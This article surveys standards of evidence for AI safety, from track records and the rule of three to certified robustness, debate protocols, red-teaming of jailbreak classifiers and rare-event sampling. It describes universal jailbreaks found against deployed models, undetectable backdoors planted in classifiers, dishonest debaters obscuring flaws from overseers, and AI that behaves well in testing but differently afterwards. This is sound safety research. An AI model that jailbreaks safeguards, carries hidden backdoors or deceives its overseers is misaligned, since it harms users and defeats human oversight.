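# Intermediate standards of evidence for AI safety, between worst-case proof and typical-case track records

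## What worst-case proof and track records each require

A standard of evidence for AI safety is a rule about what a developer must show before other people rely on an AI system. At one extreme, a worst-case standard requires evidence that no permitted input or situation leads to unacceptable behavior. At the other, a typical-case standard requires only evidence of good behavior on the inputs and situations people usually meet, most often a track record. An intermediate standard requires more than a track record but less than proof over all situations, and it relies on a stated assumption to make up for the missing proof.

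The difficulty is older than modern AI. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, looked at computers that control aircraft, trains and industrial plants. They quoted a requirement for civil transport airplanes of fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. They wrote that such requirements often strain engineers' ability to build the software, and even more often their ability to show that the finished software complies.

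Suppose a company uses an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by taking actions on its own, to administer its computer systems. The agent creates accounts, installs updates, changes permissions and deletes old files, taking one million actions a day. Even if each action has only a one-in-a-million chance of causing a serious failure, such as wiping a database that has no backup, the agent will cause about one such failure a day on average. If the failures are independent, the company has a 63% chance of at least one on any given day, and less than one chance in a thousand of getting through a week without any.

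### The parts of a safety claim

A safety claim has five parts: the situations it covers, who chooses them, the failure it rules out, the probability of failure it allows, and the confidence in the claim. If the vendor of this agent announces only a failure probability of one in a million, nobody can check the claim until the vendor supplies the other four parts.

A failure probability holds only relative to some distribution of inputs or situations, called the reference distribution. Littlewood and Strigini point out that when people speak loosely of a program's reliability, they mean its reliability in a particular environment. The same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to convert a figure from one environment to the next. A developer who states a failure probability therefore has to name the reference distribution.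 For the agent, that might be the requests it receives in an ordinary month at this company.

Who picks the situations matters as much as the set itself. If exactly one phrasing in a million makes the agent wipe the database, the failure probability is one in a million when staff choose phrasings at random, but 100% when an attacker knows that phrasing and uses it. Testers choose situations too, and *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) notes that developers' existing test cases often do not follow the distribution in operation. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) compared two widely used sets of harmful test prompts with 9,089 real chatbot queries and found that the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries.

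The failure needs a definition that someone can apply. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, by the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, gives a compact notation. Write M for the AI system, x for an input and M(x) for the action the system takes. C is a catastrophe detector, a procedure that labels an output as catastrophic or not, and D is the reference distribution. The quantity of interest is then

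P(C(M(x)) = 1), with x drawn from D.

Whatever C misses falls outside the claim. A detector that recognizes deleted databases and overlooks leaked passwords supports a claim about deletion only.

Developers must also choose a unit for measuring failure, such as per action, per hour or per task. Two developers who choose different units can draw quite different conclusions from the same test record. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers a dangerous task with four steps, where an AI agent tried each step ten times and failed every time. It calculates how many attempts the agent could make in deployment while keeping its chance of completing the whole task at or below 1%, with 97.5% confidence. The record supports at least 169 attempts if a failed attempt sends the agent back to the start, but only 10 if the agent keeps the steps it has already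 passed.

Whoever bears the risk should decide how much probability of failure to allow. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who heads the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, told NDTV that governments should set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence. Those levels have to account for scale. Littlewood and Strigini report that even the aviation figure of one in a billion per hour leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

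Confidence in a claimed failure rate is a separate number from the rate itself. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) argues for treating confidence formally, because people can rarely be certain of a claim about safety or reliability. From the same tests, a developer might be 95% confident that the agent fails at most once in a million actions, and 99.9% confident that it fails at most once in 430,000.

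A published result can lack most of these parts. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that a reader given a failure rate of 0%, with no denominator or rounding rule, cannot even tell whether the count was exactly zero. A complete version of the vendor's claim would be that, on requests that arise in the company's ordinary work, the agent destroys data beyond recovery in at most one action in a million, with 95% confidence.

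### How the two extremes fill in the parts

| Part of the claim | Worst-case standard | Typical-case standard |
|---|---|---|
| Situations covered | Every permitted input or situation | Those that people usually meet |
| Who chooses them | Anyone, including an attacker | Ordinary users, in the course of ordinary work |
| Failure ruled out | Any behavior that a specification forbids | Failures that users or operators notice |
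| Probability allowed | Zero | Low enough that failures seldom appear in the record |
| Confidence | As high as trust in the proof and its model of the world | As high as the length of the record allows |

Even a worst-case proof does not provide certainty. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes proving that a system satisfies a safety specification relative to a world model, a mathematical description of the system's surroundings. Littlewood and Strigini had already pointed out that a proof about software can contain a mistake. They also noted that the proof applies to a formal description of the product and its environment, so careful reasoning cannot correct a mismatch between that description and reality.

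Changing an entry in the table gives an intermediate standard. Starting from the worst case, a developer can keep "every permitted input" but assume a bounded adversary, with limited input changes, computation, time or access. Or the developer can leave the attacker unlimited and raise the allowed probability of failure from zero to some small number. When a direct proof is out of reach, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* offers an option of this second type, a proof that bounds the probability of violating the specification.

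Other changes start from the typical case. A developer can keep ordinary use as the reference distribution and estimate tail risk, the probability of a severe failure too rare to appear in ordinary testing. Or the developer can narrow the definition of failure to high-stakes actions, any one of which can do unacceptable or irreversible harm, and rely on the track record for everything else.

Some proposals change two entries at once. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) replaces formal verification with statistical testing, so the developer accepts both a small failure rate and a fixed chance that the true rate is higher than the certified one. Examining the entries separately is still useful because each change adds its own assumption. For example, a standard that covers only weak attackers is of little use to a company that faces strong ones.

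### Where the burden of proof falls

Writers who start from theory tend to put the burden on the developer, and many of them take the attitude from computer security. An attacker needs one hole. A designer who has closed every hole that anyone thought of has not thereby shown the system secure, and nobody in the field treats "no one has broken it yet" as a proof. *The Alignment Trap* (2025) carries this over to advanced AI: if one failure could be catastrophic, good average behavior is "a dangerous comfort", and a more capable system is also better at finding rare ways to fail. (It may also behave well in testing and differently afterwards.)

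An asymmetry in the stakes supports the same conclusion. On this view, a fairly rough argument that a system is dangerous is enough reason to hold it back, but the argument for switching it on has to be strong. Some who hold this view would accept a short list of assumptions, each very likely to be true, that together rule out catastrophe, rather than require a theorem that the AI will do good. Among policy proposals, *Affirmative safety* (2024) suggests that regulators could require developers to formally verify that powerful systems behave safely within provable capability bounds. *Safety Cases* (2024) would have developers present a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause significant harm in a particular setting.

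Writers who start from observation expect weaker AI systems to cause smaller failures, for the same underlying reasons, before any system causes a catastrophe. They expect developers to notice these failures, work out the cause and repair it. They also doubt that anyone will wait for proof before releasing AI systems, which makes knowledge gained from use more valuable. Experience with other technology gives this view some support. The Bell telephone switches in the United States ran complex software and, according to an account that Littlewood and Strigini cite, met a requirement of at most three minutes of downtime a year. Operating statistics, rather than a proof, showed this. The account covers only the period up to January 15, 1990, when there was a large outage.

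Whether developers can learn what they need from a growing track record in time depends on whether the worst failures of a very capable system appear first in milder, survivable forms. If some of them do not, the record can contain no sign of trouble until one of those failures occurs.

### The rule of three

A track record does support a definite number, and the derivation is short. Let p be the true probability of failure in one trial, and let the trials be independent. The chance of getting through N trials with no failure is (1 − p)^N. The larger p is, the less likely a clean run becomes, so the 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would still happen 5% of the time:

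(1 − p)^N = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives N × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/N. This result, called the rule of three, means that if N independent trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure probability is about 3/N.

The approximation is fairly accurate even for small samples. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, gives the exact bounds as 13.9% after 20 clean trials and 5.8% after 50, where the rule gives 15% and 6%. Drug safety staff have used the rule for decades to put an upper bound on the risk of a side effect that no patient in a trial had, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* finds it in the medical literature as early as 1975. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises medical reviewers to ask how thorough the methods for detecting harm were before trusting a count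 of zero, and this applies to AI as well.

For the company's agent, a bound of one in a million requires N = 3 million trials without a failure at 95% confidence, or 4.6 million at 99%. If one trial fails, the developer needs about 4.7 million trials in total, with no second failure, to establish the same bound at 95% confidence.

This agent takes three million actions in three days, but that many actions without a failure shows only that it probably fails no more than once a day on average. Suppose the company wants at most a 1% chance of any such failure in a year. The agent takes 365 million actions a year, so the probability of failure per action must be below about 3 in 100 billion. Supporting that claim would take about 110 billion actions without a failure, or 300 years of operation. In general, to claim at 95% confidence that a period of any length carries at most a 1% chance of failure,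 a developer needs about 300 failure-free periods of that length.

Littlewood and Strigini express the weakness of clean records as odds. If an observer with no prior belief about a program sees it run for some time without failure, the observer should give it even odds of running that long again without failing. After three clean days, this observer should give the agent a 50% chance of another three.

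Independence is easy to overstate because test cases tend to come in families of similar items, which tend to pass or fail together. By Kaur's rough correction, a test with families of 25 and a correlation of 0.1 within each family has an effective size of about 29% of its nominal size. Three million such actions therefore provide as much evidence as fewer than 900,000 independent ones.

The upper bound on the failure rate also depends on the formula used. *Bounding the Black Box* uses Hoeffding's inequality, a general-purpose bound that the paper describes as "notoriously conservative". After three million clean trials, it gives an upper bound of about 7 in 10,000, some 700 times looser than the rule of three.

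### Two tests for any standard

A standard is useful for deciding on a release only if a developer can meet it and meeting it lowers the risk by an amount that someone can state.

Kaur's figures help show whether developers can meet a given bar. Suppose an evaluator wants less than a 5% chance that a bad model produces no harmful outputs during testing. The evaluator needs 299 prompts if "bad" means a harm rate of one in 100, and 299,572 if it means one in 100,000. The larger number exceeds Kaur's working limit of 100,000 for a feasible test, and the largest of the eight public test suites she examined has only 2,100 items. An agent in a simulated company can get through trials much faster, provided the simulation is faithful and something reliable checks the results.

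An upper bound on risk reduces that risk only when a standard based on it keeps a system out of use or forces the developer to repair it. Suppose the company refuses any agent that cannot complete three million trials without a failure. An agent that would fail ten times a day has practically no chance of passing, and one that would fail once a day has a 5% chance. The rule also rejects about a quarter of the agents that would fail only once in ten days. The company can use figures like these, along with some idea of how reliable the candidate agents are, to estimate how many failures the rule prevents.

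A finished worst-case proof would do even better, bringing the probability of every forbidden behavior to zero insofar as the specification is complete and the world model is accurate. It is disputed whether anyone can finish such a proof for an agent like this one.

An argument from a clean run, meaning a test with no failures, depends mainly on how well the test represents actual use. DNV, a company that certifies ships and industrial systems, recommends in *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* that developers report an upper bound and the assumptions behind it, rather than reporting that they found no failures. One of those assumptions is that the situations in the test follow the same distribution as those in operation. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues similarly assume that success rates in deployment will be no higher than those measured in the test, and they state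 that the test does not check this. If an attacker picks the requests, the test no longer represents use. Failures may cluster on inputs that ordinary work almost never produces but the attacker sends every time. In that case, as Kaur shows, a clean run of any length puts no upper bound on the failure rate in use.

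## Guarantees against adversaries with stated limits

A developer can make a claim that holds when an attacker picks the inputs, provided the claim states what the attacker cannot do. The claim might limit how far the attacker can change an input, how much computation the attacker can run, or how many hours of skilled work the attacker can spend. Limits on input changes and computation allow mathematical proofs, while a claim that limits hours rests on trials in which skilled people try to break the system.

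### Limits on how far an input can change

The best-developed guarantees of this kind come from image recognition. An attacker can often make a classifier (a program that assigns each input to a class) give a wrong answer by altering a photograph too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers proposed many defenses, and stronger attacks later broke most of them. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, instead proved that no change below a certain size can alter the answer.

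Randomized smoothing wraps an existing classifier f in a simple procedure. The procedure makes many copies of the image, adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel, runs f on each copy and returns the most common answer. Let pA be the probability that f gives the leading answer on a noisy copy, and pB the probability that it gives the runner-up. The smoothed classifier then gives the same answer for every image less than a distance R from the original, where

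R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Distance here means the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations. R is the certified radius.

Suppose σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01. Then Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, so R = 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16. A distance of 1.0 is enough to turn one pixel from black to white, or to shift 1,000 pixels by 8 steps each on the usual 255-step scale.

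The proof works by finding the least favorable classifier that fits the measured probabilities. That classifier separates the two answers with a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change, so a change of size δ lowers the probability of the leading answer from pA to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − δ/σ). At δ = 1.16 this reaches 50%, where the vote can go either way. Every other classifier with the same probabilities does at least as well, so the developer does not need to know how f works. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from these probabilities alone.

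A developer has to estimate pA by sampling, so the certificate comes with a confidence level. By the rule of three, about 300 noisy copies that all receive the same answer support pA ≥ 0.99 at 95% confidence. Ten times as many copies, again with identical answers, would support 0.999, which raises R only to about 1.55. To certify much larger changes, the developer must add more noise, which makes the classifier less accurate. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the best smoothed classifier gave a correct answer with a certified radius of 0.5 for 49% of images. For a radius of 3.0, the best result was 12%, from a classifier that recognized only 44% of unaltered images.

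The certificate guarantees that the answer stays the same, not that it is correct, so a misclassified photograph can have a large certified radius. It also doesn't cover changes that a person would consider trivial but that alter many pixels, such as shifting the whole picture slightly to one side.

For images, a small distance is at least a reasonable stand-in for "looks the same to a person", but text has no such stand-in. If someone changes "2016" to "2026" in an instruction to the company's agent about which backups to delete, the agent destroys the wrong data because of one character. Translating the instruction into French changes nearly every character but keeps the meaning. The mathematics is also hard to apply to text, because language models read tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed list, and *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented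 Alignment* (2026) points out that Gaussian noise is ill-defined for such inputs. An attacker can also write whatever prompt seems likely to work, instead of editing an innocent one.

Researchers have therefore replaced the noise with random edits. SmoothLLM, a defense against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to give answers it should refuse), makes N copies of a prompt, alters some characters in each and takes a majority vote over the model's responses. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) states its guarantee formally. If α is the probability that a randomly altered copy fails as an attack, the defense holds with probability

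Σ C(N, t) αᵗ (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed over t from N/2 (rounded up) to N.

With ten copies, this comes to 99.4% when α = 0.8 and 37% when α = 0.4. Voting therefore helps a great deal if most altered copies fail, but hurts if most still work.

The calculation of α assumes that an attack always fails once k or more of its characters are altered. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) reports that this assumption rarely holds. Across two families of attack, success rates fell exponentially as the number of altered characters grew, rather than dropping to zero. The paper proposes a weaker assumption, that attacks fail with probability at least 1 − ε after k or more alterations. A developer can estimate ε from known attacks, but the guarantee then depends on the next attack behaving like the known ones, and attackers have good reason to look for one that behaves differently.

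*Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) gives a theoretical analysis of smoothing defenses in general and presents one that needs no access to a model's internals. For SmoothLLM, at least, a developer can meet the standard and compute a probability, but unlike Cohen's radius for images, that probability depends on an assumption about a property of the attacker's prompt that the developer does not control.

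### Limits on computation

Cryptographers usually claim only that an attacker who uses at most t steps of computation has at most probability ε of breaking a system. Suppose a secret key has 128 random bits and attackers can do no better than guess. An attacker who tries 2⁸⁰ keys, about a trillion trillion, finds the right one with probability 2⁻⁴⁸, or less than 4 in a quadrillion. The claim also covers stronger attackers, since trying ten times as many keys makes success ten times as likely. Its weak point is the assumption that nobody has a method much better than guessing. Cryptographers usually cannot prove this, so they rely on many years of failed attempts to find such a method.

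AI safety researchers have applied this way of thinking to oversight, where a person must judge work that is too complex for them to check. In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue about an answer, breaking the question into smaller ones until they reach one that a human judge can settle. For example, if one system writes a long program and the other criticizes it, the argument might narrow to which version of a software library the company has installed, which the judge can look up without understanding the program.

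The original proof assumed debaters with unlimited computation. When computation is limited, a dishonest debater can split an easy question into hard ones. Suppose it claims that a huge number is prime when the number is really the product of two large primes. It divides the smaller numbers into ranges and claims that no range contains a factor. Both debaters can use a quick test to find that the number is not prime, so they know that at least one of these claims is false. But finding out which one requires factoring the number, which neither can do in a reasonable time, so the honest debater cannot point to the flaw. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it also came up in experiments with debate.

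In 2023 Brown-Cohen and others proposed doubly-efficient debate, in which an honest debater with limited computation can always win. In return, the debaters must write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. For a long program, this means documenting why every part of it works. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, tried to avoid that cost by giving the two debaters different jobs:

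1. The prover splits its claim into subclaims.
2. The estimator assigns each subclaim a probability of being true.
3. The prover picks one subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right.
4. The debaters repeat the process on that subclaim until they reach a question for the human judge.

The prover gains from an error in the estimator's probabilities only if it correctly identifies the direction of the error. If the prover hides one false subclaim among q subclaims, and neither debater can find it, the estimator gives each subclaim a 1/q chance of being false. Whichever subclaim the prover picks, the estimate is probably off by only 1/q, so the prover gains very little.

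The theorem shows that an honest prover with a suitable argument can secure a minimum expected payoff against any estimator, however powerful. It also shows that for any dishonest prover, some estimator with limited computation can keep the prover's average payoff at or below a level set by how often the prover is right, plus a small error η. If training brings the debaters to an equilibrium of this game, and suitable arguments exist for nearly all questions, the prover answers correctly with probability above 1 − 5ε, where ε is a small number the developer chooses.

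This assumes that the human judge is right about the smallest questions and that the AI can answer every subquestion its argument raises. The argument must also be stable, which means that small errors in the subclaims cause only small errors in the conclusion. If each subclaim is wrong with probability at most e, the conclusion may change with probability at most ρe, where ρ is a modest number. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies support. Overturning the majority takes errors in a quarter of the favorable studies, so ρ is 4. The protocol rejects a true argument if it is unstable, so a failure of this assumption makes the system less useful but does not let false claims through.

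The amount of computation required is harder to judge. The theorem's limit on the estimator's computation grows with 1/η², and η has to shrink by a factor of ρ at every level of the argument. If an argument has ten levels and each claim depends on two subclaims that must both be true, then ρ is 2, and 95% accuracy requires a 1/η² of about 42 billion. The human judge, however, answers only one question per debate, while checking the argument in full could take 1,024 answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues claim a saving in computation only for arguments much more stable than this one.

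The accuracy figure is also an average over questions from a stated distribution, so it does not hold when an attacker picks the questions. An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong, and three of the authors found and fixed the error.

Limits on computation also restrict the people who inspect an AI system. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. A dishonest company can plant a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key get any application approved by changing a few minor details. The bank's tests on ordinary applications do not reveal the backdoor.

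Goldwasser and colleagues proved two versions of this result. The first works for any classifier and uses a digital signature, a code that is easy to check but that nobody can feasibly forge without the key. An inspector who can only submit inputs to the original and altered classifiers cannot feasibly find an input on which they differ. The second covers particular training methods, including one for simple networks with a single hidden layer. For these methods, even an inspector who has the complete network and all its training data cannot tell whether the network contains a backdoor. Both proofs assume that certain mathematical problems are hard, as most of cryptography does.

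Suppose a training method produced only classifiers that no small change to an input could fool. If someone could plant an undetectable backdoor in one of them, the result would be a classifier that small changes could fool on every input, but that no feasible inspection could distinguish from the original. Passing a limited inspector's checks would therefore not show that a finished classifier is safe.

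The result applies only when someone deliberately plants the flaw, and the version with full access to the network does not extend to today's large language models. How the flaw is planted also matters. Goldwasser and colleagues suspected that backdoors planted by tampering with the training data would be detectable, and *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) expresses the same view in its title.

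Smoothing gives partial protection without requiring the developer to find the backdoor. Cohen's theorem holds for any f, including one with a hidden flaw, so no trigger smaller than the certified radius can change the smoothed classifier's answer. Goldwasser and colleagues analyzed a defense of this type and showed that the defender must know how large the trigger can be. A dishonest trainer who knows what noise the defender will add can prepare a trigger that survives it. In the extreme case, the defender would need so much noise that the classifier became useless on ordinary inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues also considered requiring the trainer to prove that it ran the training procedure honestly. Such a proof would have to cover the random numbers used in training, since the trainer can hide a backdoor in them.

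### Limits on effort

For chatbots already in public use, developers mostly rely instead on red-teaming, in which they pay people to attack the system and then report how much effort it took to break it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published detailed figures for its Constitutional Classifiers. These are separate AI models that screen a chatbot's prompts and answers for dangerous material, such as help with chemical or biological weapons. The attackers looked for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed harmful answers to nearly all questions in a domain.

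For the first trial in *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) invited 405 people and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 people took an active part. The researchers estimated the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417, and warned that the estimate may be too high because it relies partly on what participants reported. None of the 113 submissions got answers to all ten target questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model gives. The system also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it impractical to deploy.

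Anthropic then opened a version of the system to the public for a week in February 2025. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people together spent about 3,700 hours on it. Four of them got through all eight questions, all in the last two days. Anthropic judged one of their methods universal and another borderline, and paid the four a total of $55,000.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested four more systems in the same way. In the table, an attack is universal if it drew answers to every target question that were at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

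| System | Effort | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| First trial (Sharma and colleagues) | About 4,720 hours | None |
| Public trial (Anthropic) | About 3,700 hours | One, and one borderline |
| Earlier design, tested again (Cunningham and colleagues) | 695,000 queries | Four, after 27 hours on average |
| Classifier that reads prompt and answer together | 226,000 queries | One, after 100 hours |
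| Two-stage version | 569,000 queries | None in the trial; outside experts later found some |
| Final version | 198,000 queries, about 1,736 hours | None |

The final version is also far more practical, refusing 0.05% of ordinary traffic, but it is unclear how much safer it is. Cunningham and colleagues compare the systems by counting attacks that obtained answers to more than five of the eight questions. The earlier design had 13, or 0.019 per thousand queries, and the final version had one, or 0.005. Because the final version's rate is based on a single event, its 95% interval runs from about 0.0001 to 0.028, which includes the earlier design's rate. The two-stage version had a clean record in the trial, but experts outside the trial attacked it successfully with automated tools and a good deal of effort.

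Experts at the UK government's AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Jailbreaking one system for requests about biological misuse took 10 minutes of expert time, while another system released six months later took more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long. The gain did not extend to every other kind of request. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who leads the institute's attack team, put the effort at 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content.

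The institute's 2026 results are similar. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the institute spent six hours developing a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which worked on every harmful cybersecurity request that OpenAI had flagged. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) also gives about six hours for OpenAI's newest chatbot. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, and the institute could not verify how well the final version worked. For the next model, GPT-5.6, OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of graphics-chip time to search for universal jailbreaks automatically. According to the security company Penligent, OpenAI's own report on the model states that the institute still found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of testing before launch, some within hours.

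Attacker effort can also be measured in dollars. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that studies AI security, ran 1,500 attacks against each of four leading models, combining techniques that others had published. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) puts the cost of finding a universal jailbreak at about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The search found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so the cost for those models exceeds $14,200. OpenAI had fixed the attacks that the institute reported before launch, which may explain part of the difference. FAR.AI's attackers also had a narrower set of techniques, and the organization describes its standard as a floor, so a search that finds no jailbreak is evidence about attackers who work the way the testers did.

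The simplest way to estimate how a system that survived N hours of attack would fare against an attacker with 10N hours is to treat every hour as an independent trial with the same chance of success. The reasoning behind Littlewood and Strigini's even odds then gives the system a chance of N/(N + 10N), or one in eleven, of surviving 10N more hours. After 1,736 hours without a successful attack, an observer with no other information should therefore give an attacker with 17,360 hours about a 91% chance of success. To claim with 95% confidence that an attacker with 1,000 hours has at most a 1% chance, a developer would need about 300,000 hours without a successful attack, more than 60 times the effort in Anthropic's first trial.

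The equal-chances model could be wrong in either direction. Testers who keep trying the same ideas add hours without adding much evidence, and an attacker who repeats those ideas for 10N hours may get no further. But attackers also learn, which makes later hours worth more than earlier ones. In Anthropic's public trial, all four successes came in the last two days of seven. If each success had been equally likely to come on any day, this would happen less than 1% of the time. Anthropic announced cash prizes on the third day, which may partly explain the timing. A trial that stopped after five days would have found no successes. Near misses can give some warning. The first trial produced no universal jailbreak, but nine submissions got substantial answers to more than six of the ten questions.

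It is even less clear how much a given number of hours reduces harm. Sharma and colleagues offer a rough, illustrative model in which a weapons project has many steps and the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer for each. An attacker who needs ten such answers would get all of them only 0.6% of the time. The 0.6% figure is correct only if the steps are independent, but a universal jailbreak is dangerous because one method works on all of them.

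A developer can partly enforce a limit on effort, unlike a limit on input changes, because attackers who use its service have to spend those hours where it can watch them. Anthropic notes that it did not change the classifiers during the week of its public trial, whereas in real use it could investigate users who repeatedly trigger them and fix weaknesses as they appear. The trial also gave participants automatic feedback on whether an answer was detailed enough, which a real attacker would have to find out by trying to follow the answer. A developer loses this control once it publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior. Attackers can then run the model privately and remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot repair the copies.

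## Estimating rare failure probabilities by sampling

If nobody is choosing inputs to cause a failure, a developer can take ordinary use as the reference distribution and ask how often a severe failure happens by chance. Estimating a failure probability p to within about 10% by direct sampling requires around 100 failures, and therefore about 100/p trials. For a failure that happens once in a billion trials, that is 100 billion trials. Statisticians have two main ways to reduce this number. Importance sampling draws from a distribution in which failures are more common, then reweights the results to correct for the change. Subset simulation estimates the probability in stages, using a series of intermediate events that lead up to the failure.

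### Unusual inputs and unlucky outputs

A failure can be rare because the input that causes it is unusual, or because an ordinary input only occasionally produces a harmful output. The second kind occurs because language models normally choose each token at random, according to its probability, so the same request can get a different answer each time. If Q(c) is the probability that input c leads to a harmful output, the overall failure probability is the average of Q(c) over the reference distribution.

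If the company's agent fails on one request in a million, the cause could be a single bad phrasing, as in the earlier example, or a one-in-a-million chance of failure on every request. A tester who repeats a few other requests thousands of times will learn nothing about a single bad phrasing. If every request carries the same risk, an attacker can't find a phrasing that is more likely to fail and can only keep sending requests until one does.

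Most safety tests vary the inputs and sample only one or a few answers to each. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured how much this approach misses. They took 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public test set, and gave them without any jailbreak to five open models trained to refuse such requests. For each request, they compared one greedy answer, in which the model picks the most likely token at every step, with 10,000 randomly sampled answers. A separate AI judge scored each answer from 0 to 1, and they counted scores of 0.75 or more as harmful.

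| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Sampling more answers can also change which model looks safer. With few samples per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but beyond 1,000 samples it gave harmful answers to more requests.

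The right-hand column is sensitive to mistakes by the judge. If a judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, 63% of requests would show at least one "harmful" answer even for a model that never gave any. The result for Olmo-3-7B suggests that this judge makes fewer such mistakes. If its false alarms are spread evenly across requests, it wrongly flags at most about one in 50,000 of that model's answers. At that rate, false alarms would explain only a small part of the 74% for Llama-3.1-8B.

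### How importance sampling works

Importance sampling uses an altered version of the model that fails often. For a given request, let p(x) be the probability that the original model produces output x, and q(x) the probability that the altered model does. Let h(x) be 1 if the output is a failure and 0 otherwise. The failure probability is

μ = Σ p(x) h(x), summed over all outputs.

Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) leaves the total unchanged:

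μ = Σ q(x) · [p(x)/q(x)] · h(x).

This is an average over the outputs of the altered model, so the developer can draw N outputs from that model and compute

μ̂ = (1/N) Σ [p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)] · h(xᵢ).

The weight of an output x is p(x)/q(x), its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered model. If the altered model produces a certain failure 50,000 times as often as the original, each occurrence counts as 1/50,000 of a failure. Both models assign a probability to every token they might pick, so a developer with access to both can calculate the weights exactly. The estimate is unbiased, meaning it is right on average over many repetitions, provided the altered model can produce every failure that the original can.

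Suppose that, on a certain request, the agent deletes the live database with probability 8 in a million and overwrites it with an old backup with probability 2 in a million. The true failure probability is then 10 in a million. Here are two altered versions of the agent:

| Failure | Original agent | Version A | Weight in A | Version B | Weight in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes the database | 0.000008 | 0.4 | 0.00002 | 0.0000001 | 80 |
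| Overwrites the database | 0.000002 | 0.1 | 0.00002 | 0.5 | 0.000004 |

In 1,000 outputs, version A fails about 500 times, and each failure has a weight of 0.00002. The estimate is 500 × 0.00002 / 1,000 = 0.00001, which matches the true value, with a standard error of about 3% of it. Direct sampling would need 100 million outputs to be as precise.

Version B also fails about 500 times in 1,000, but almost always by overwriting the database. The estimate is then 500 × 0.000004 / 1,000 = 0.000002, which is five times too low. About one run in 10,000 includes a deletion, whose weight of 80 raises the estimate to 8%, which is 8,000 times too high. Those few runs make the method right on average. A developer who does one run will almost certainly get the low figure and see no sign of the error in the data, because every failure has the same small weight.

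Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the variance of the estimate into two parts:

Var(μ̂) = (μ²/N) · [(1 − r)/r + χ²/r].

Here r is the altered model's failure probability, so the first part shrinks as its failures become more common. The second part depends on χ², which measures how much the altered model's mix of failures differs from the original's. For version A, χ² is zero because deletions make up 80% of its failures, as they do for the original agent. For version B, χ² is about 3 million, which makes the standard error 80 times the true probability, compared with 10 times for direct sampling with 1,000 outputs.

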